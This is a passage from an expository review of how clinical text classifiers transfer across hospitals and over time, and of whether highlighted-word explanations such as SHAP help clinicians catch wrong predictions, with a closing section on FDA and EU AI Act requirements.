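Any of these models could highlight "knee" in the description of a knee operation, and a doctor would approve whether or not the model transfers well.

Pandian and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the loss. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far two institutions differed in their codes and in the words used for each code. It accounted for 41% of the variation in performance, compared with 16% for the share of words that the two institutions had in common. The measure helps explain why models fail, but it is less useful as an early warning because calculating it requires codes from the new institution, and anyone who has those can test the model directly.

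The size of the loss varies a lot between studies:

- *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model* describes a model that codes the severity of injuries. Its accuracy was 0.897 on the internal test set and 0.713 for 244 patients at another hospital. The paper calls this a slight decrease, but the share of wrong codes nearly tripled.
- *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* reports a smaller loss. A language model trained on notes from a sleep clinic in Bern had an F1 of 0.92 there and 0.88 on American discharge summaries, although doctors in Bern often group a patient's risk factors in one section instead of listing them as separate diagnoses.

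### Notes from later years

A classifier can also lose accuracy at the same hospital over time, as patients, forms and writing habits change. Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, tested a model both over time and across sites. The model detects self-harm in the short notes that nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. It was trained on notes written at a Melbourne hospital between 2012 and 2017.

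| Test notes | Number of notes | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, same years | 79,823 | 0.84 |
| Same hospital, next four years | 329,655 | 0.84 |
| Regional hospital 150 km away | 316,877 | 0.78 |

The model's overall performance did not change over four more years, but it fell at a regional hospital 150 kilometres away. Self-harm was slightly more common in the regional notes (1.7% compared with 1.4%), which would normally make a high score on this measure easier, so the real loss may be a little larger than the measured drop. Rozova and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to differences in language and in the self-harm itself, which more often involved swallowing medication at the regional hospital.

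They also used SHAP to analyse how individual words influenced the predictions in each set of notes. Such analysis can help explain a loss, but they could measure the loss only because experts had labelled the regional notes. Labelling took up to 20 hours per 1,000 notes, or as much as 6,300 hours for the regional hospital alone. Looking at highlights takes far less time, which probably explains some of its appeal as a substitute for labelling.

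One system's stability over four years at one hospital does not guarantee that another system will be stable. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a three-month trial in which a system processed 884 new notes in the background. The system did worse on these than on older notes, which the paper attributes to changes in documentation and in the mix of patients. *Validation is not enough* argues more broadly that a test on later notes or at another hospital estimates performance only under conditions like those of the test. A hospital that introduces a new form will therefore have to test again.

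### A study with both external validation and integrated gradients

*Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Kotula, Martin and colleagues, 2025) lets us compare what the two methods contribute. The researchers trained models on 284,302 patients in Chicago to predict whether ward patients would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours, then tested them on 248,055 patients in Wisconsin. The models used vital signs and laboratory results, and most also used medical concepts that software had extracted from the notes.

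| Model | Area under the precision-recall curve in Wisconsin | AUROC in Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| No information from notes | 0.199 | 0.870 |
| Concepts as embeddings learned from scratch | 0.158 | 0.860 |
| Concepts as embeddings from a medical language model | 0.208 | 0.859 |

Kotula and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the model in the middle row because it was the simplest one that used notes. Its most important concepts included "nothing by mouth", chemotherapy, transplanted tissue and dialysis, which are sensible signs of serious illness. But the model had the lowest area under the precision-recall curve of the six they compared, and it did worse than the model that used no notes.

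The explanation therefore did not show whether the notes helped. External validation showed that they added little or nothing. Integrated gradients produced a list of concepts that a clinician might want to see beside the prediction, which is how Kotula and colleagues present it.

The list also couldn't include anything specific to Wisconsin, even though integrated gradients ran on Wisconsin patients. The researchers had removed every concept from the Wisconsin notes that didn't occur in the Chicago data, to keep the two hospitals' data consistent.

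### Do better explanations go with better transfer?

Even if a sensible-looking list of words is weak evidence of robustness, a good result on a faithfulness test might still indicate that a model will transfer well. The closest evidence comes from general rather than clinical text. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on one kind of review and tested its accuracy and explanations on other kinds. The table shows results for a model trained on Yelp reviews, with both faithfulness measures rescaled so that higher is better.

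| | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the classifier | 96.9 | 86.8 |
| Sufficiency, integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Sufficiency, random scores | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Comprehensiveness, integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Comprehensiveness, random scores | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The classifier got worse on the unfamiliar reviews, while its explanations appeared to become more faithful. The random scores improved about as much, so the apparent gain came from the texts or from the model's response to missing words. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend always including random scores in such tests. A hospital that compared only the first and second numbers for integrated gradients would have drawn the wrong conclusions about both its explanations and its classifier.

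They also trained new classifiers on only the top-scoring words and checked whether more faithful attribution methods produced more accurate classifiers. Across the pairs of datasets, the correlation between accuracy and sufficiency ranged from −0.67 to 0.97, with no clear pattern. Each correlation compares only a handful of attribution methods, so any relation that wasn't very strong would be hard to detect.

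Similar explanations in different settings weren't a good sign either. Integrated gradients ranked words similarly whether the model had trained on the same kind of review or a different kind, yet classifiers trained on its top-ranked words were among the least accurate. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that methods whose rankings differ more depend less on accidental patterns in the training data. It's also possible that integrated gradients ranks certain words highly whatever the model has learned.

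Some training methods improve both explanations and transfer to unfamiliar texts. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) combines robustness training with guidance from the model's own explanations. This made the explanations more faithful in most settings, and accuracy on unfamiliar texts mostly improved or stayed about the same. But a method can have both effects without either one predicting the other. Edin and colleagues also trained medical-coding models to withstand small changes, but their aim was to improve the explanations.

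No study of clinical notes seems to have measured the quality of many classifiers' explanations at the institutions where they were trained and correlated it with their loss of accuracy elsewhere, although the data exist. Pandian and colleagues tested each of 44 models at 43 other institutions, a design that would allow a much better test than a few pairs of review datasets.

### Stable explanations and stable predictions

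Naylor and colleagues swapped a few words in a note and measured how much the explanation changed, which is different from measuring how much the prediction changed.

For predictions, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, use a simple measure:

$$\mathrm{MVS}(p)=\frac{1}{|V(p)|}\sum_{p'\in V(p)}\mathbf 1\bigl[M(p)\neq M(p')\bigr]$$

$V(p)$ is the set of rewordings of text $p$ that keep its meaning, and $M$ is the model's answer. The first measure is the fraction of these rewordings that change the answer, so it is 0.1 if one in ten does. The second measure is 1 if any rewording turns a correct answer into a wrong one or the reverse, and 0 otherwise. This stricter measure matters to a patient whose doctor happens to use such a wording.

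A model's prediction can stay the same while its explanation changes. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.60 if a note contains "palliative", "hospice" or both, and 0.05 otherwise. If both words appear, each has a Shapley value of 0.275. If an editor removes "hospice", the prediction stays at 0.60, but the Shapley value for "palliative" doubles to 0.55. This change is correct, because "palliative" alone now accounts for the increase from 0.05 to 0.60.

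Suppose a hospital sends an alert whenever the predicted risk exceeds 0.50. The classifier gives one note a risk of 0.52, with "sepsis" contributing 0.40. A typing error in a minor word lowers the risk to 0.48. "Sepsis" still ranks first with the same score, so the explanation looks stable, but the hospital no longer sends an alert.

Even a model's confidence is a poor indicator of whether its predictions are stable. Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 small open language models on 1,761 rewordings of medical exam questions, after a clinician confirmed that the meaning was unchanged. Changes in confidence were only weakly associated with changes in the answer. Models with extra medical training weren't consistently more stable than general ones either, so a developer who wants stable predictions has to measure stability directly.

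### Using the scores to choose tests

Attribution scores are most helpful for robustness when developers use them to decide what to test. Developers can't check every word in a hospital's notes, so they can start with the twenty that have the highest scores. If "palliative" is near the top, they can search the new hospital's notes for it, read a few sentences containing it, and test versions with "not indicated" or "declined". If an age is near the top, they can test the neighbouring ages. For "nothing by mouth", they can ask whether ward staff write it before every routine operation.

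Much of this requires no labels from the new hospital. For the invented bag-of-words model, the change in the average prediction is the word's weight times the change in how often it occurs:

$$0.55\times(1.00-0.10)=0.495$$

The average predicted risk is 0.105 at hospital A, so it will be 0.60 at hospital B. A word count would have revealed this before anyone used the model at hospital B. Comparing vocabularies without the scores is less efficient, because many words differ between hospitals and most of them hardly affect the model. For a transformer, the calculation is only a rough guide, since a word's effect depends on its context.

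We can't tell from the count whether the higher prediction is wrong, because hospital B might really have sicker patients. The scores also don't cover words that were absent from the original notes. If another hospital writes "comfort measures" where hospital A writes "palliative", the model may miss those patients, and nobody could learn from hospital A's highlights that the phrase needs testing. Staff at the other hospital are more likely to think of testing it.

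A few outcomes can settle the more extreme cases. If hospital B followed up ten patients, there would be a 91% chance that at most one of them died. If the predicted risk of 60% were correct, that chance would be below 0.2%. Detecting a smaller loss, like the one at the regional Australian hospital, takes many more labelled notes.

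## What do clinicians do with highlighted words?

A hospital that has tested a classifier on its own patients still has to decide whether to show clinicians the highlighted words beside each prediction. The usual argument for showing them is that doctors who can see what a prediction depends on will accept good predictions and reject bad ones. Testing this requires an experiment that measures people's decisions, but most studies ask clinicians which explanations they like. Few of the studies that do measure decisions use clinical notes, so much of the evidence comes from medical images and general text.

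### What clinicians say they want

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians, 25 of them nurses, about a model that predicts death in hospital from intensive-care admission notes. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- Words highlighted by LIME.
- Words highlighted by attention weights.
- The three most similar past patients who had the predicted outcome.
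- Reasons for and against the prediction, written by GPT-4.

Fifteen participants preferred GPT-4's reasons, 12 preferred LIME, and none preferred attention. Twenty-one complained that the attention highlights had little to do with the outcome, since they included words like "of" and "with". LIME did better largely because its words, such as "intubated", matched what the clinicians were already thinking. Showing clinicians similar patients increased their trust more than either kind of highlighting, and Hou and Wang recommend adding such evidence to explanations. But the clinicians rated similar patients as the method they would least like to use in practice.

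These are measures of plausibility. GPT-4 received the note and an outcome and had to argue for and against that outcome, so its explanation, which was the most popular, contained no information about how the classifier works. The similar patients were also a biased selection. If the model predicted death, the display would show only patients who had died, even if seven of the ten most similar patients had survived.

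The survey also never asked the clinicians to judge whether a prediction was right, and they could not have learned from the four displays how well the classifier performed overall. It was right for 87.9% of the test patients, while predicting that every patient would survive would have been right for 89.6%. Unlike that rule, though, the classifier did identify some of the patients who died.

Interviews with cardiovascular professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* gave similar results. Many participants approved of SHAP because its top factors were the ones they expected. One said of a blood test for heart failure that it "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another admitted they didn't know what a SHAP value is. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, nurses and physicians rated explanations as important before seeing any, and their ratings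 did not change significantly afterwards. Clinicians want explanations, but these findings don't show that explanations improve their decisions.

In a German study, *Explaining care need assessment surveys*, Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues (2025) used attribution to find phrases that they hoped would help experts improve the official criteria for assessing care needs. They trained a medical language model on text notes from 72,680 applications for long-term care benefits to predict how much care each person needed, then combined the token scores from many notes into lists of important phrases. One of the researchers judged whether the top 20 phrases for each task belonged on the list. This is a reasonable way to explore a large archive, but no assessor used the highlights to make a decision.

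### Experiments that measured decisions

Hur and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant experiment, comparing SHAP output with explanations written for clinicians. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) summarises the result as natural-language explanations outperforming raw SHAP scores for clinical decision-making. How much this matters depends on the measure, because an explanation that makes doctors follow advice more often is an improvement only if the advice is right, and is dangerous otherwise.

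The best evidence about wrong advice comes from a randomised trial with chest X-rays. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the X-ray regions the model had used.

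Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed.

| Model | Change without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped modestly, but they did not fully offset the harm from the model's bias.

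In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one of these models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the explanations obviously wrong and expected participants to notice.

If a clinician received predictions from both models, about four in five would have to come from the standard model for the AI to help overall, or about two in three with heatmaps. The margins of error are too wide to confirm this improvement, but either way a hospital would gain more from removing the biased model than from explaining its predictions.

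The result may not apply exactly to clinical notes. Connecting bright ribs with the patient's age takes some thought, while anyone can read a highlighted "82-year-old". Clinicians might therefore find a biased text model easier to spot, or they might find it easier to miss, because age does matter in pneumonia and the highlight would look sensible.

Other image studies also find little benefit from adding an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The surgeons improved mostly because they switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it, and the heatmap did little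 to help them tell when the AI was wrong. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, which is a reason for some caution about the more favourable results in this field.

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) summarises an experiment with photographs of skin conditions, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Primary care physicians and lay people made diagnoses with an AI prediction alone, with written explanations from a language model, or with pictures of similar conditions. When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 14.6% with the prediction alone and by 21.1% with the explanation. Physicians were less misled by bad explanations. Their accuracy rose by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the explanation, but the difference was not significant. The explanations made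 physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could matter when they decide whether to order another test.

Some studies are more encouraging. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises research in which visual annotations helped clinicians, and ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice. Doctors can therefore also trust a good model too little. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit too, but it tested only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that simply made people agree more would also have appeared to help.

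### Accepting right answers and recovering from wrong ones

A fair experiment has to measure both cases. If the AI is right in a fraction $a$ of cases, a person's overall accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy}=aC+(1-a)R$$

where $C$ is how often the person agrees with the AI when it is right and $R$ is how often the person reaches the right answer when it is wrong. An explanation that makes people more compliant raises $C$ and lowers $R$. One that helps them judge should raise both.

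*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found an explanation that did raise both. Participants answered logical reasoning questions about short texts from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

| Support | Agreement when AI was right | Recovery when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
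| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People given the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone but left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

This is the opposite of what happened to lay people with the skin photographs, probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument, while someone without medical training can't check whether a skin lesion has the features an explanation describes. If so, the value of an explanation depends mostly on whether the reader can verify it, which is easier for a diagnosis code than for a risk of death.

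*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on general questions, explanations increased people's reliance on the model's answers, including wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when they noticed inconsistencies in the explanation. Highlighted words don't form an argument, so they give clinicians fewer inconsistencies to notice.

### Why highlights are persuasive

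Readers supply their own medical explanations for highlighted words. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that a heatmap shows where a model found something important but not what it found, and that people tend to assume it was the feature they would have used themselves. In a discharge summary, a highlighted "daughter" could suggest to one doctor that the patient is frail and to another that there is help at home. The classifier may only have learned that the word appears in a template for patients who go to a nursing home.

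A doctor may also accept a wrong prediction because the highlighted words are familiar, like those in the list the cardiovascular professionals approved of.

Highlighting may also increase trust regardless of which words are marked. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment on general text in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the researchers had chosen the words at random. A hospital could test this on its own staff, for example with the method used in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. The researchers shuffled the features and their contributions in ten cases and gave clinicians these explanations without telling them they were false. If clinicians accept advice just as often with shuffled highlights as with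 the real ones, they are not using the content of the explanation.

Checking also takes time, and highlighting a long note is meant to spare doctors some of the reading. *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019) suggests that crowd workers adapt to longer documents, possibly by relying more on the highlighted text. Doctors may be more careful than crowd workers, but they are also busier.

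### Finding a passage and judging a prediction

Highlighting can help someone find a passage without helping them judge a prediction. In *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023), people labelled general texts in which important words were coloured. They worked faster with attention-based colouring than with random colouring in two of three experiments. SHAP, LIME and attention led to similar speed and accuracy, so the choice of method may not matter much for this purpose.

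Faster decisions are not necessarily more accurate, though. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a system for kidney medicine and obstetrics that displays feature importance and a patient's risk over time. Clinicians' accuracy was 10 percentage points higher with the system, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p=0.619$). Junior clinicians took about 32% less time, while their accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.0%. There were only three of them, so this is not evidence that the system harms junior doctors in general, but measuring only time would have missed the drop in accuracy.

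Source citations can help with both tasks if readers check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions before and after seeing a language model's answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also judged whether each source cited with the model's answer supported it. Answers with at least one supporting source were more often correct, and physicians who were wrong at first were more likely to correct their answer when they found a supporting source.

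Checking sources is more promising than highlighting, because a source can contain evidence that the physician didn't already have. But checking may not have caused the improvement, since a physician who already finds an answer convincing may be more willing to say that a source supports it.

### Hiding predictions that may be wrong

If explanations don't help people notice wrong predictions, developers could try withholding those predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of respiratory failure, but this time without explanations. Some clinicians saw every prediction, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful ones.

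The table covers the diagnoses where the system identified a potentially harmful prediction. Undertreatment is the share of needed treatments that clinicians left out, and overtreatment is the share of unneeded treatments they gave.

| Condition | Correct treatment decisions | Undertreatment | Overtreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
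| Wrong predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions brought overtreatment back to its usual level but left undertreatment as high as before. Clinicians had confirmed that they understood the message, yet some may still have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have it. The experiment also favored the method, because the researchers decided which predictions to hide using the true diagnoses, which a hospital's software wouldn't know.

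*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides the remedies for overreliance into those that explain the system and those that make users consider the evidence themselves. A simple version of the second approach would be to have doctors record a judgement before they see the prediction. This takes more time, which is probably why hospitals find highlighting more attractive.

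### Explain each prediction or validate the model?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam conclude from problems of this kind that hospitals shouldn't rely on explanations of single predictions to make AI safe. They want thorough validation, including at other hospitals, and compare this to how medicine uses drugs that trials have shown to work, even when nobody fully understands the mechanism. They think explanations are more useful to developers looking for faults.

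Others consider that too sweeping. In *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), Julia Amann and colleagues argue that the value of an explanation depends on how well the system has been validated, what role it plays in the decision and who uses it. A more basic objection to relying on validation alone is that, even if a model is right for 90% of patients, a doctor can't tell from the validation whether today's patient is among the other 10%.

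That objection would be decisive if explanations reliably identified the 10%, but in the X-ray trial they didn't, even though the researchers had made the faults obvious. So for predictions that a doctor can't check against the note, such as the risk of death, Ghassemi and colleagues have the stronger argument on current evidence. Their argument is weaker for tasks like medical coding, where the reader can check the suggestion.

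There is also evidence that explanations can help developers. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* describes experiments in which word-level explanations helped people choose a classifier that would generalise, and participants improved another by removing features that looked unreliable. Unlike a doctor with a patient waiting, these participants had time to examine the model and a reason to suspect it.

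### What regulators ask for

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in guidance it finalised in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The 2022 version asked developers to describe in plain language the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the validation results. According to Malcom and Smith, the FDA wants the logic to be transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review the reasoning.

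When software suggests a diagnosis code, token scores could supply part of the information a professional needs, because the professional can review the basis for the code by reading the highlighted sentence. Token scores would help less with a predicted risk of death, because the reader can't work out the number from the words. In both cases, the developer would have to describe the training data and validation results separately.

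The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats many AI medical devices as high-risk. Their developers must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must report their accuracy and known limitations. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later date.

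The Act doesn't prescribe SHAP, integrated gradients or any other method. It separately gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for a list of uses that excludes most medical devices. EU data protection law gives people some rights against decisions made solely by a machine, but these rarely apply in hospitals because a clinician usually makes the final decision.

A developer could present token scores as one of the tools that help users interpret the output. But the Act also requires safeguards against overreliance, and the X-ray trial is a reason to doubt that highlights are such a safeguard. To show that they are, a developer would need to give clinicians wrong predictions with and without highlights and compare how many they reject in each case.
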